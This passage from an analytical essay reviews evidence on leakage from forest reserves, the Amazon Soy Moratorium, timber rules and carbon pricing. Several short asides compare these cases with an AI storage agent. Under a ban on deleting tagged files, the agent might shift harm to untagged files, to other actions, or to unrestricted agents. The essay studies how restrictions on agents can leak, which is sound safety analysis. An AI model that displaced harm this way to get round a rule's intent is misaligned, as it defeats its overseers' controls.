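Balmford and colleagues cite this study as evidence that conservation often causes leakage, and single out the national parks that slowed clearing inside their borders, but the figures for those parks are less clear. Among parks that kept or gained forest and had forest nearby, losses exceeded the background rate at 4 of 18 in the first kilometre outside the border, 3 of 17 between 1 and 5 km, and 7 of 17 between 5 and 10 km. In four of those last seven, the band held less than 2 square kilometres of forest, so clearing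 a small patch would produce a large percentage loss. On average, forest grew in the two nearer bands and shrank by about 4% in the outer one, though the changes varied widely between parks.

In one of the most important cases, the evidence for leakage also depends on which background rate is used. Nyungwe in Rwanda and Kibira in Burundi adjoin each other and were analysed as one park. The forest around them shrank by about 32% in the first kilometre and 76% between 1 and 5 km. Unprotected forest shrank by 79% in Rwanda as a whole and by 83% in Burundi, so compared with the national rates, the loss was slightly lower than expected between 1 and 5 km and much lower in the first kilometre. Compared with the regional figure of 9.3%, the same losses look like severe leakage.

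Pfeifer and colleagues found parks whose surroundings lost more forest than their country's average. But they had no forest data from before the parks existed (Nyungwe dates from 1933), so they could not test whether clearing rose when protection began. They acknowledged this limit and called for satellite images going back to the 1970s.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Reserves | Land examined outside | Compared with | Result |
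|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller and colleagues (2019) | 2,575 that slowed clearing | Adjacent land | Wider landscape | Leakage at 11.8%, blockage at 54.8% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 3,376 | Bands out to 15 km | Bands further out | Slower loss next to the boundary |
| Lui and Coomes | 60 | 0–10 km | 10–25 km | Leakage pattern at 5 |
| Ford and colleagues | 120 | 10 km | Matched unprotected land | Leakage pattern at 55 |
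| Pfeifer and colleagues | 423 | Bands out to 10 km | Average loss in the region | Faster loss near some reserves |

Much of the gap between Fuller's 12% and Ford's 46% may come from what each compared the reserves' surroundings with. The wider landscape often includes farmland, roads and towns, so it sets a high baseline for clearing, and a remote reserve's surroundings will look spared. Matched controls may be as remote as the reserve, so they set a lower baseline, which the surroundings can more easily exceed. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and the true rate of leakage could lie between the two figures.

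A comparison with no baseline is even less reliable. *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas* (2026), for example, reports about 4,113 square kilometres of mining-related forest loss within 10 km of reserves, nearly three times the loss inside them. Mines might have opened on much of that land even without the reserves, so the ratio alone is not evidence of leakage.

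How far from a protected area researchers look for displaced clearing also matters. According to *Impact of protected areas on deforestation in Madagascar from 2000 to 2023*, a study plan with no results yet, most research on protected areas uses a 10 km zone. The Madagascar team will measure out to 20 km and take its controls from beyond that. But a study of reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon shows that displaced clearing can travel much further.

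Silva and Nunes (2025), in *Leakage Effects from Reforestation*, analysed 805 municipalities between 2000 and 2023, using tree plantations as a stand-in for reforestation. They estimated that every 100 hectares of new plantation led to about 12 hectares of clearing in other municipalities. The effect was detectable up to 150 km away and strongest after two years. This probably happens because plantations replace pasture and ranchers move their cattle to newly cleared land. The displacement was no smaller where ranchers kept more cattle per hectare.

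The 12% figure divides the area cleared by the area planted, not by the harm avoided, so it is not quite a leakage rate as defined here. It also counts a hectare of native vegetation as equal to a hectare of plantation. If the cleared forest held twice as much carbon per hectare as the new trees would, the loss would offset about 24% of the carbon gain. Planting trees also differs from protecting them, because a plantation takes land that someone is already using, whereas a reserve may cover forest that nobody was about to clear.

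If clearing displaced by a reserve travels as far as the cattle did, a 10 km zone will miss most of it. The error could even make leakage look like blockage. If farmers barred from a reserve clear forest 20 km away, a study like Lui and Coomes's would count that clearing in its comparison area. This would raise the baseline and make the land next to the reserve look better protected than it is. *Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data* (2026) describes a related error, in which leakage into nearby control areas makes the reserve itself look more effective.

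Some differences are probably real. A reserve can displace clearing only if it stops some, and many stop little. Spracklen and colleagues looked separately at 1,804 reserves with similar terrain on both sides of the boundary and found that the median reserve cut forest loss by only 13%. In Asia the median reserve had no effect. Huais and colleagues found that just 34% of reserves in the Chaco worked, and blamed poor funding and weak law enforcement. When a study includes many reserves like these, its low count of leakage partly reflects unenforced rules.

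Pressure on the land also varies. In the Fuller review, a reserve's size and official category did not help predict spillovers, but national population density and income did. Lui and Coomes note that their five suspected cases are mostly in Central Africa, where logging companies have been opening new forest. They suggest that developers may have targeted the land beside those reserves whether or not anyone had been driven out of them.

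### Why clearing may fall outside a reserve too

Researchers have proposed several causes of blockage but have tested few of them. One is that enforcement extends past the reserve's boundary. *The Deforestation Menace*, a working paper on the Brazilian Amazon, argues that protected territory can deter offenders because it is monitored more closely. People clearing forest nearby may then also face a higher risk of being caught. Lui and Coomes add that some conservation programmes deliberately work in the land around a reserve. In such cases the lower clearing outside results from that work, so it should not be expected around reserves without a similar programme.

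Poor access is another possible cause. Fuller told Mongabay that the Brazilian reserves in her second study formed a connected network, and that illegal roads through so much protected land may no longer have seemed worth building. Without those roads, unprotected forest along the route is also hard to reach. But she also thought the network may have pushed much of the clearing in a different direction. If so, the reserves caused blockage nearby and leakage further away, and a study of the adjacent land would detect only the blockage.

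*Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data* lists local conservation norms, tourism and expectations about future land-use rules among the ways a reserve can affect clearing nearby. Tourism can make standing forest worth more to people living beside it. Expectations can reduce or increase clearing. Someone who expects the reserve to expand soon has little reason to plant a crop that takes years to pay off, but may have a strong reason to clear a field now and claim it, as in defensive farming.

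These explanations apply to AI agents only by analogy. In the storage example, a monitor that reviews every deletion on the disk might make the agent more careful with untagged files, as patrols do for forest outside a reserve. Disabling a bulk-delete command to protect the tagged files would resemble the missing road, because it would also make the untagged files harder to delete. Expected future restrictions seem less likely to restrain an agent that has one job to finish and no stake in the disk afterwards.

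## What happens when a ban covers one product, species or region?

A ban on harming a category protects a kind of thing wherever it is, unlike a reserve, which protects a place. The closest parallel in conservation is the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a pact under which companies refused to buy soy grown on recently cleared Amazon land. It almost ended the direct clearing of Amazon forest for soy, and farmers planted most of their new fields on land cleared years before. Estimates of how much clearing moved elsewhere range from no detectable amount to about half of what the pact prevented.

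### What the moratorium forbade

*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) traces the pact to a Greenpeace campaign that linked soy traders to deforestation and exposed them to boycott threats. In 2006, the companies that bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy agreed not to buy or finance soy from newly cleared land there. They later moved the cut-off for clearing from July 2006 to July 2008. The pact was temporary at first, but after several short extensions the parties made it indefinite in 2016. Each year, analysts compared satellite maps of soy fields with maps of deforestation and listed the farms that had broken the rule, so traders could avoid them.

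The ban applied only to soy grown on Amazon land cleared after a cut-off date. It did not stop ranchers from clearing Amazon forest for cattle. Farmers could still plant soy on the between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of Amazon land that had been cleared before that date. The ban also did not cover the Cerrado, the savanna that borders the Amazon, so traders could buy soy grown there on land cleared the previous year.

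The Amazon soy moratorium was still stricter than Brazilian law. The law requires Amazon landowners to preserve 80% of their land and lets them clear the rest (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*), but under the moratorium traders would not take soy from newly cleared land even when the clearing was legal.

Farmers mostly obeyed the pact. Before it, nearly a third of the Amazon's new soy fields directly replaced forest. Afterwards almost none did, although the area under soy more than tripled. This is like the storage agent deleting no tagged files. But total clearing may not have fallen, because a farmer could plant soy on a pasture and the rancher who had used it could clear forest for a new one.

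### How much clearing it prevented

Rausch and colleagues estimate that 1.8 million hectares were spared in the first ten years, a 35% reduction in clearing in the areas at risk from soy. The margin of error is about half the estimate in either direction.

The figure comes from an earlier analysis on which Rausch also worked. Before 2006, people cleared about 3.2% of the forest on soy-suitable land in the Amazon each year, and about 2.7% on similar land in the nearby Cerrado. Over the next decade the rates fell to 1.1% and 1.3%, so the drop was about 0.7 percentage points larger in the Amazon. On land unsuitable for soy, where a soy pact should have little direct effect, the two regions barely diverged, so a general crackdown on Amazon deforestation probably doesn't explain the difference. After allowing for this and other differences, the researchers attributed a 0.66-point fall in the annual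 clearing rate to the pact.

They also looked for displaced clearing. Clearing of soy-suitable land in the Cerrado did not increase significantly more near the Amazon border than further away. Clearing did not speed up in the parts of the Amazon that nobody monitored for the pact, and soy farmers did not clear significantly more forest for other uses. But because each of these tests compares one place with another, they would miss displaced clearing that was spread evenly over the Cerrado or took place in another country.

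The pact also seems to have reduced some clearing for cattle pasture, which it did not forbid. This is blockage from one product to another. According to Rausch and colleagues, many of the benefits for forests came from outside soy farms. Someone who cleared forest for pasture could once hope to sell the land to a soy farmer later. The pact permanently shut that land out of the main soy market, which made clearing it less profitable.

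In *Expansão da soja na Amazônia brasileira*, Pede (2021) found no statistically significant effect of the moratorium on soy-driven deforestation, though soy did expand onto land already in use for other things. If she is right, the moratorium prevented little clearing and so had little to displace. The larger estimate of the moratorium's effect seems more convincing, partly because clearing fell significantly only where monitors or an official property register could link it to a particular farm, which is where a ban with real penalties should have had an effect.

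### Where the soy and cattle went

Moffette and Gibbs (2021), in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon*, found that the moratorium led farmers to plant more soy in the Cerrado, mainly on pasture and other land that was already clear. They used distance from the Amazon to look for displaced farming, which they expected to be most common just across the border. Pede also found a shift onto pasture near the border.

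The moratorium aimed to stop deforestation, and moving soy onto old pasture doesn't clear any forest. Strictly speaking, the move caused leakage only to the extent that people later cleared forest to replace the pasture, though all of it would count as leakage if we measured hectares of soy.

A second ban began in 2009, when major slaughterhouses started agreeing to stop buying cattle from newly deforested properties in the Amazon. Moffette and Gibbs found that these agreements did increase deforestation in the neighbouring region. A plausible reason is that soy had already taken some of the spare pasture there, leaving less open land for ranchers who moved in.

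The same could happen as bans on an AI agent accumulate. The storage agent might respond to its first ban by compressing files, which harms nobody. Once it has compressed everything it can, a second ban may lead it to do something harmful. Testing only the first ban would then lead us to underestimate the harm from the second.

### Why clearing moved within Brazil but hardly abroad

Restricting soy in one place can also raise its price, which encourages farmers far from the border to clear land. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, estimated this effect with a model of the world economy in which farmers decide how much forest to convert and what to grow. They simulated the years 2011–2016 without the moratorium, then again with a ban on converting forest to farmland in municipalities where members of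 the pact bought at least 75% of the exported soy.

In the second simulation, people cleared 409,000 fewer hectares in the restricted areas but 104,000 more elsewhere in the Amazon, 67,000 more in the Cerrado and 44,000 more in the rest of Brazil, a domestic leakage rate of 53%. Other countries lost roughly 13,000 more hectares, a cross-border rate of about 3%. The net worldwide saving was about 180,000 hectares of forest, or 44% of the saving in the restricted areas.

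Domestic leakage was high because the restrictions covered only 10% of Brazil's forest, leaving farmers plenty of other forest to clear. Villoria and colleagues also simulated wider policies, including company promises not yet carried out and import rules that the European Union or China might adopt. Their headline range for domestic leakage, 43–50%, covers existing and proposed policies. The estimated leakage from the moratorium alone is slightly above that range.

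| Policy simulated | Brazil's forest covered | Leakage within Brazil | Leakage abroad | Forest saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 10% | 53% | 3.3% | 180,000 ha |
| Moratorium and companies' global pledges | 13% | 47% | 3.0% | 288,000 ha |
| Moratorium and all exporters to the EU | 15% | 43% | 2.9% | 398,000 ha |
| Moratorium and all exporters to the EU or China | 16% | 43% | 2.9% | 417,000 ha |

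Wider coverage saves more forest. It also lowers the leakage rate, but slowly, because most forest remains unrestricted even in the last row. The two import scenarios assume that exporters would apply the rule to everything they buy. If they instead sent their deforestation-free soy to Europe and the rest elsewhere, the benefit would be smaller.

The cross-border rate is low because Brazil competes mainly with the United States for sales to China. China bought about 68% of the soy traded internationally in 2017–2018, nearly all of it from those two countries. When Brazil supplies less, American farmers replace most of it. In the model, they do so by planting soy on existing farmland, so American forest loss rises by less than 150 hectares. Bolivia and Paraguay have large forests that farmers could clear, but they sell mainly to Europe and so respond less to a shortage in China.

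This result may not hold for other products. Oil palm grows mostly in climates that also support tropical rainforest, so no equivalent of the American soy belt can absorb the demand. Villoria and colleagues note that cross-border leakage is substantially higher for palm oil than for soy. Even for soy, the low rate covers only deforestation, and growing more soy in the United States may damage prairies and wetlands. The simulation also ends before the trade war between the US and China, which considerably changed soy trade from 2018.

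The domestic rate of 53% is less certain than it looks because it depends on assumptions about how productive new farmland would be and how much yields would rise with prices, although varying these assumptions did not overturn the conclusions. The simulated ban was also stricter than the real one. It stopped all conversion of forest to farmland in the covered municipalities, including conversion to pasture, so the simulation could not show whether farmers would switch from soy to cattle on the same land.

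The model also estimates a smaller benefit, with the moratorium preventing about 82,000 hectares of clearing a year in the restricted areas. That is less than half the 180,000 a year implied by the satellite comparison's estimate of 1.8 million over a decade. The two findings on leakage are easier to reconcile, because price-driven clearing would be spread across much of Brazil, and a comparison of land near the border with land further away could easily miss it.

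### The end of the pact

The moratorium collapsed in January 2026. Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, had passed a law ending tax breaks for companies whose environmental standards went beyond legal requirements, and other soy states had passed similar laws. Brazil's antitrust agency was also investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel. The association that represents Cargill, Bunge and other large traders withdrew from the moratorium, as did companies outside the association, including Amaggi and Glencore (Mongabay, 2026). By July, the moratorium's website listed no signatories.

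Sá Pessoa reported that Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws on 12 August but also ruled that the voluntary pact was constitutional. The traders' association thinks the ruling is unlikely to bring the pact back, according to Mongabay's shorter version of her story.

Rausch and colleagues forecast that ending the moratorium will lead to 1.4 million hectares (±0.67 million) more deforestation over ten years than continuing it would. This is about 17% of the area that the Brazilian Amazon lost in the past decade. The forecast uses the earlier estimate of the moratorium's effect and leaves out some recent changes, such as the growth of the biofuel industry in the Amazon.

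The net loss across Brazil could be smaller than the loss in the Amazon if leakage also works in reverse. If about half the clearing the pact prevented had moved to other parts of the country, farmers who return to the Amazon might clear less in those places. An extra 1.4 million hectares of clearing in the Amazon would then mean roughly 0.7 million more in Brazil as a whole. This is only an illustration, because roads and farms built elsewhere in the meantime will remain, and nobody has yet measured what happened after the traders left.

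The details of the forecast also help explain why the ban could protect forest without limiting soy production. Farmers already growing soy in the Amazon had 1.7 million hectares of eligible cleared land on their own properties, enough to expand the crop by almost 20%. Rausch and colleagues detected no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas covered by the pact and in nearby areas outside it. The ban ruled out growing soy on newly cleared forest, but planting on land that was already cleared was a fairly cheap and less harmful alternative.

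### When the product itself becomes scarce

Loggers in the US Pacific Northwest had no such alternative when the government protected old-growth forest there. The leakage rate within North America was roughly 80%, based on figures Balmford and colleagues take from a 2004 analysis by the economists Wear and Murray. Any extra logging on other continents would raise the total.

Unlike the soy moratorium, which let farmers keep expanding their crop, the logging rules took timber off the market. Builders still wanted softwood, and wood from another region would serve them about as well.

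The rate is in board-feet, so it doesn't show how much of the environmental benefit was lost. The restrictions would have done net damage only if each board-foot cut elsewhere did more than about 1.25 times the harm of one cut in the protected forests. That seems unlikely where the protected forest was old growth, which takes centuries to replace. But Balmford and colleagues think the additional logging probably had substantial effects on wildlife. Daigneault and colleagues found that harvest leakage is a poor guide to carbon leakage, so the carbon balance may differ too.

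When a ban covers trade in one species, buyers may not accept another species as a substitute. A collector who wants a particular parrot might accept a similar one that the ban does not list, and trappers could then turn to that species. If the collector wants only the banned bird, the legal trade may shrink without harming other parrots, or smugglers may keep supplying the bird, which would be a breach of the ban and not leakage. In this respect, an AI agent clearing a disk is more like a builder buying softwood than a collector, because deleting a gigabyte of untagged files frees as much space as deleting a gigabyte of tagged ones.

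### A global estimate

*Measuring the deforestation that did not happen*, a 2026 preprint, attempts to measure displacement between countries, covering 28 that account for 87% of global deforestation. It concludes that leakage offset 43% of the reductions it identified, a much higher rate than the soy model gives.

The reductions are relative to a simulated world in which people clear forest purely for farm profits and no policy stops them. Knoke, Cueva and colleagues (2025) described the method in an earlier version, *Global deforestation rates deviate from a profit-oriented baseline*. They first fitted their model to deforestation in a period when, they assumed, conservation policy had no effect. The simulated land managers plan 30 years ahead without knowing future profits. They consider many random scenarios and choose a mix of forest, crops and pasture whose profit should not fall too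 far below the best possible in any of them. If a country then cleared less forest than its simulated land managers did, the researchers counted the difference as a reduction.

In that earlier version, Latin America cleared 18% less forest than in the simulation and Asia 8% less, while Africa cleared 6% more. The 2026 preprint infers leakage from correlations between decreases in clearing in some countries and increases in others.

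This is weak evidence that reduced clearing in some countries caused the excess clearing in others. Knoke and colleagues attributed excess clearing in countries such as Malaysia, Madagascar and Paraguay to causes other than farm profits. They suggested that subsistence needs may have raised clearing in parts of Africa, and election promises in parts of Asia. If that clearing would have happened anyway, counting it as displaced would inflate the leakage rate. The simulated baseline could also be too high, because successful conservation can raise crop prices, which leads the simulated land managers to clear more. Knoke and colleagues thought it unlikely that this had exaggerated the reductions.

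The 43% also measures something different from the soy model's similar domestic rate. The preprint treats each country as a single unit, so clearing that moved from one part of Brazil to another is already counted in Brazil's total. This makes the figure more comparable to the soy model's cross-border rate of 3%. Some of the gap could be real, because the preprint covers clearing for every farm product, including those with no equivalent of existing American farmland to absorb demand. But the evidence is only correlational, so 43% is better treated as a rough possibility than as a measurement.

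### The same restriction in Brazil and Britain

Where production moves may matter more than how much of it moves. This is why, in Balmford and colleagues' two hypothetical programmes, restoring Brazilian soy land would probably benefit wildlife overall, while restoring British cropland would probably harm it.

The calculation measures gains and losses in extinctions, combining crop yields and trade data with estimates of how much farming in each country adds to extinction risk. It assumes that other countries replace all the lost crops, in proportion to existing trade. The British programme does its damage in Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Ukraine and Poland.

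Complete displacement is a pessimistic assumption. It is higher than even the rate for timber in the Pacific Northwest, and farmers might grow some of the replacement crops by raising yields on existing fields. If farmers abroad replaced only half the lost production, the damage there would be roughly half as large. The Brazilian programme would then look better still, and the British one would break even if the damage abroad under complete displacement were twice the gain at home. Balmford and colleagues expect that damage to exceed the gain substantially, so the British programme could still cause a net loss at a considerably lower displacement rate.

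The calculation also assumes that other countries replace the lost Brazilian soy in proportion to their current exports, so some of the replacement is grown in Argentina and Paraguay, where farmers might clear more habitat. In Villoria and colleagues' model, most of it comes from existing farmland in the United States. If that is more realistic, the damage abroad is probably smaller and the case for restoring Brazilian land stronger.

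Balmford and colleagues are most concerned about conservation in wealthy countries with relatively little wildlife, such as those in north-western Europe, because these countries can easily import whatever they stop growing. A company would be in much the same position if it tagged its least valuable files as protected and left the most valuable ones untagged.

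## How much do carbon rules leak?

Economists who forecast the effects of a carbon price expect, on average, about 27% of the emission cuts to leak. Studies of actual carbon prices find no clear leakage through trade in goods, some through electricity, and a definite shift of investment to places without a carbon price. The forecasts may be too high, but most of these studies examine only one route by which emissions can move, and few report a leakage rate.

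Most of this evidence concerns emissions trading systems. A government limits the total emissions of the power stations and factories in the system, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them. The price of a permit is then what it costs to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide. According to Chen and colleagues, 38 of these systems were operating in 2025 and covered about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Their review, published in February 2026, compares forecasts with later evidence from systems around the world.

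### How emissions get out

The most familiar cause of leakage is lost competitiveness. A carbon price makes regulated steel or cement more expensive, so customers may switch to a foreign producer who doesn't pay it. Over time, the steelmaker may build its next plant abroad.

Carbon rules can shift emissions through fuel prices, even if no factory moves. When one region burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and people elsewhere burn more. In *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026) simulated climate policy in the European Union and found that more emissions leaked this way than through competitiveness, except when fuel producers responded strongly to prices and fuel users responded weakly. AI agents that share a resource could produce a similar effect. If a rule stops one agent from querying an overloaded database, the database speeds up and other agents may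 query it more.

Technology works in the opposite direction, as a form of blockage. A carbon price encourages companies to develop cleaner methods, which unregulated companies may also adopt. The fourth route is income, because carbon pricing changes what people earn and buy. Models give different results on whether this raises or lowers emissions elsewhere.

Emissions can also leak through gaps in a scheme's coverage. Many schemes exempt small plants, and Chen and colleagues cite models in which this shifts production to exempt firms that pollute more. In another model of the power-sector scheme in the north-eastern United States, higher electricity prices led firms and households to burn fossil fuels directly.

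*Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models a cap that covers firms but not households. In the model, households cut their fossil fuel use much less than they would under a cap on everyone, so firms must cut more to meet the same overall target. Because the paper compares the partial cap with a wider cap rather than with no cap, the result shows who bears the burden of a partial rule but does not establish leakage as defined here.

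### What forecasters expect

Chen and colleagues kept 64 studies after excluding observational ones with a medium or high risk of bias. Of the 41 forecasting studies among them, 25 reported leakage rates that could be compared. These ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. The mean is only illustrative because it mixes different countries, industries and policies.

The reviewers ran a regression on 217 estimates from these 25 studies to see why the forecasts differ. The regression estimates how the leakage rate changes with one feature of a forecast when the other measured features stay the same.

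Systems that cover more of the world's emissions have lower forecast leakage rates, by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of global emissions covered. Leakage also depends on which countries join. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts, because China has a large market and makes many energy-intensive goods.

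Measures against leakage lower the forecast rate by about 9 points, a third of the average. The regression covers two such measures, a charge on the carbon in imports and a subsidy tied to a company's output. Taken separately, the import charge lowers the rate by about 8 points. The estimated reduction from the subsidy is between 6 and 7 points but is not statistically significant, perhaps because few of the forecasts included one.

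The regression gives no sign that a higher carbon price causes more leakage. Each extra dollar is associated with a leakage rate about 0.2 points lower. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to zero, but over a difference of $50 it would add up to 10 points, about the same as the effect of measures against leakage. This doesn't show that raising the price prevents leakage. In most of the studies, the model itself calculates the price needed to reach an emissions target, so a feature such as wide coverage can affect both the price and the leakage. When the reviewers looked only at the other models, where researchers mostly set the price themselves, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

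Another reason the carbon price might have little effect on the leakage rate is that the rate is the ratio of emissions displaced abroad to emissions cut at home. If doubling the price doubles both, twice as many tonnes leak but the rate stays the same.

The choice of model made a larger difference. Forecasts from models of the whole economy were about 17 points lower than those from narrower models, although two earlier reviews found the reverse.

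### What happened afterwards

For the observational studies, Chen and colleagues pooled the results separately for four outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Transfers within firms | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

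A positive number suggests leakage, and the interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Only the interval for investment excludes zero.

These numbers are effect sizes in different units, not leakage rates, so 1.07 doesn't mean that 107% of the emission cuts leaked, and it isn't comparable with the 0.03 for trade. Some of the investment studies count a company's subsidiaries, which may emit a great deal or almost nothing.

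A small effect on trade could also mean a lot of leakage. Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes, and producing its imports emits 100 million tonnes abroad. If the carbon price raises those foreign emissions by 3%, they grow by 3 million tonnes and the leakage rate is 30%. A 9% rise would make the rate 90%, and a 3% fall would make it −30%. In this invented example, a range from −3% to 9% would be compatible with nearly every forecast in the review. If producing the imports emitted only 20 million tonnes, the same range would give leakage rates between −6% and 18%. Although the pooled result for trade looks close to zero, it is therefore weak evidence against the forecasts.

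Forecasts and observations agree best for electricity. When the north-eastern states put a price on carbon from power stations, they bought more power from outside, mainly from nearby gas plants. The pooled effect for non-coal generation is 0.39, with a very wide interval that includes zero. The effect for coal plants outside the regulated area is only 0.05, but it is statistically significant.

Measuring leakage by the amount of electricity generation that moved would overstate the carbon that leaked. A modern gas plant emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide per unit of power as a coal plant, so if imported gas power replaces local coal power, only about half of the emissions move with the generation. Cheaper gas also encouraged the switch, and one study in the review attributed more of gas's growing share to falling gas prices than to the carbon scheme.

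Chen and colleagues cite forecasts of electricity leakage of 45% for California's scheme and 42% in a separate American model. The economists who made the second forecast warned that total leakage could exceed 100%, because coal that American power stations no longer burned went to other countries and gas production increased.

The investment studies found that Italian and German firms under the EU's system expanded more outside it, especially in industries that trade heavily or can relocate easily. Chinese firms in regional trial schemes set up more subsidiaries both elsewhere in China and abroad within only about three years, at an average carbon price of around $5 a tonne. A new subsidiary is a sign that emissions may follow, but calculating a leakage rate requires knowing what the subsidiary produces and whether the company would have opened it anyway.

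### Sister firms in China and Japan

The average for transfers within firms combines opposite results from two countries. Companies in China's trial schemes moved emissions to parts of their business that the rules did not cover, while companies in Japan also cut emissions in the parts that were not covered.

*Carbon Leakage within Firm Ownership Networks* (2023) used Chinese tax records and ownership data and found that regulated firms shifted production to unregulated firms with the same owners. Emissions at those unregulated firms rose by 8.3%. Once the researchers included this increase, the schemes' total effect on firms' emissions was no longer statistically significant.

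Assessing only the regulated firms makes the pilots look much better. *The effectiveness of China’s regional carbon market pilots in reducing firm emissions* found that these firms cut their emissions by 16.7%. The sister firms' 8.3% increase is measured from a different base, so dividing 8.3 by 16.7 would give the correct leakage rate (50%) only if both groups had started with the same total emissions. If the sister firms had started with twice as much, leakage would be about 99%.

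*Evaluating regional carbon emissions trading in China*, however, examined three regions with trial schemes and found no leakage. It used aggregate emissions data, which could make a shift to sister firms scattered across the country hard to detect. The ownership data seem better suited to finding such shifts.

Arimura and Taisuke Sadayuki followed about 15,000 large facilities in Japan from 2009 to 2014, while Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama introduced emissions trading systems. In *Impact of Regional Emission Trading Systems on a Firm’s Overall Carbon Footprint*, Arimura reports that firms cut emissions by an average of 5.7% at their regulated sites in Tokyo and 1.6% at those in Saitama. They also cut emissions by 2.5% at their unregulated sites in other prefectures. He attributes this to the firms becoming more energy-efficient overall, which he says outweighed any production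 they moved.

Nobody has tested directly why the two countries differ. One possible reason is that Tokyo's scheme covers office buildings as well as factories. A company can't easily move an office's heating and lighting to another prefecture, but once it has learned to run one building more cheaply, it can do the same in its others. The Chinese firms could move production. Their leakage occurred mainly where the risk from regulators was low and the authorities allocated permits by total emissions. Under this allocation, a firm that makes less at its regulated site needs fewer permits and can make the rest elsewhere.

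Large European companies seem to have done neither. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) examined where multinationals produced their emissions from 2007 to 2014 and found no significant evidence that the EU's system had led them to shift emissions outside Europe.

A company that restricts only one of its AI agents could see either pattern. It might move the forbidden work to an unrestricted agent, as the Chinese firms did with production. Or, if it restricts the agent by improving a procedure that all its agents use, the others may become safer too. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to check what all the agents do before and after the rule.

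### Free permits

A common explanation for the small observed effects is that governments shielded the industries most likely to leave. De Santis, Guerriero and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Common Carbon Pricing Reorient Trade?* that during the EU's trial phase, from 2005 to 2007, companies received nearly all their permits free and the price fell almost to zero. Auctions became the default in 2013, but vulnerable industries still received many free permits.

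If free permits are why little production moved, they may also have led industry to cut emissions less. According to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, EU industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, where the rules were stricter. Power companies also had other reasons to change, including cheaper renewable energy, so free permits can't explain the whole difference. Even so, low leakage under a lenient rule is not good evidence that leakage would stay low under a stricter one.

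Investment moved out of the EU's system despite free permits, and out of the Chinese schemes despite a very low carbon price. Companies deciding where to build may care more about the carbon price they expect in ten years than about today's.

### Weak prices and short periods

Early studies of the EU's system may cover a period before it had much effect. One found no significant leakage in trade between 2004 and 2011. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, followed French manufacturers until 2019 and found leakage by comparing their imports of regulated products, such as steel and cement, with their imports of unregulated ones. For the average manufacturer, the system raised the share of regulated imports that came from outside the EU by 4.3 percentage points, from 29.7% to 34%. The effect was significant only from 2013 onwards.

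This is good evidence that the earlier null result was premature. Because the system became stricter over time, it is unclear whether that result came from too little time or too weak a rule. The evidence also doesn't give a global leakage rate. Coster and colleagues note that their analysis covers only one country and cannot support conclusions about world emissions.

Wang (2025), in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, tried to separate the effect of time by studying unexpected policy announcements that moved the European carbon price. After these announcements, European industries bought more carbon-intensive inputs from eight large emerging economies, including China and India. The increase peaked at about 0.2 percentage points of all inputs after two years and then faded, so a longer study doesn't always find more leakage. The French result could still last if each tightening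 of the rules causes a new shift before the previous one fades, but neither study tests this.

Another new study points away from leakage. De Santis and colleagues found that the EU's system raised imports among participating countries by 11–33% relative to their trade with countries outside it. They suggest that companies prefer suppliers who face the same carbon rules because future costs are then easier to predict. The single market could also explain such a rise, so they compared iron and steel, which the system covers, with fabricated metal products, which it does not. They found the extra imports only in iron and steel.

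That is hard to reconcile with the French evidence, in which regulated imports shifted towards countries outside the EU. Coster and colleagues compare products, while De Santis and colleagues mainly compare pairs of countries and look at each country's largest trading partners, so a shift within some firms' supply chains could disappear in their totals. De Santis and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out leakage in particular products or in the emissions that imports cause. A study from the Finnish research institute Etla found that imports into countries and sectors in the EU's system were about 4% more carbon-intensive than imports elsewhere, which suggests that measuring only the volume of trade can miss a change in its carbon intensity.

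### What no single study can see

Some researchers have calculated leakage rates from observed trade, and these are lower than the average forecast. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covered 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median rate was about 3%, but the average was 14% because rates were much higher in some cases, particularly in small open economies and in basic metals. Carbon taxes and trading systems raised the emissions embodied in imports, while support for clean technology tended to make imports less carbon-intensive.

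An OECD study of cement and steel plants, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, reached a similar figure. Its rough calculation was that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the plants' emission cuts.

These rates leave out leakage through fuel prices. A fall in the world oil price reaches every country that buys on the world market, so comparisons between importers can miss its effect, much as comparisons within the Cerrado could miss evenly spread clearing. Forecasting models can include this effect, so they would give higher rates than trade studies even if both were accurate. If Böhringer and Rosendahl are right that fuel prices usually matter more than competitiveness, the omission could explain much of the gap.

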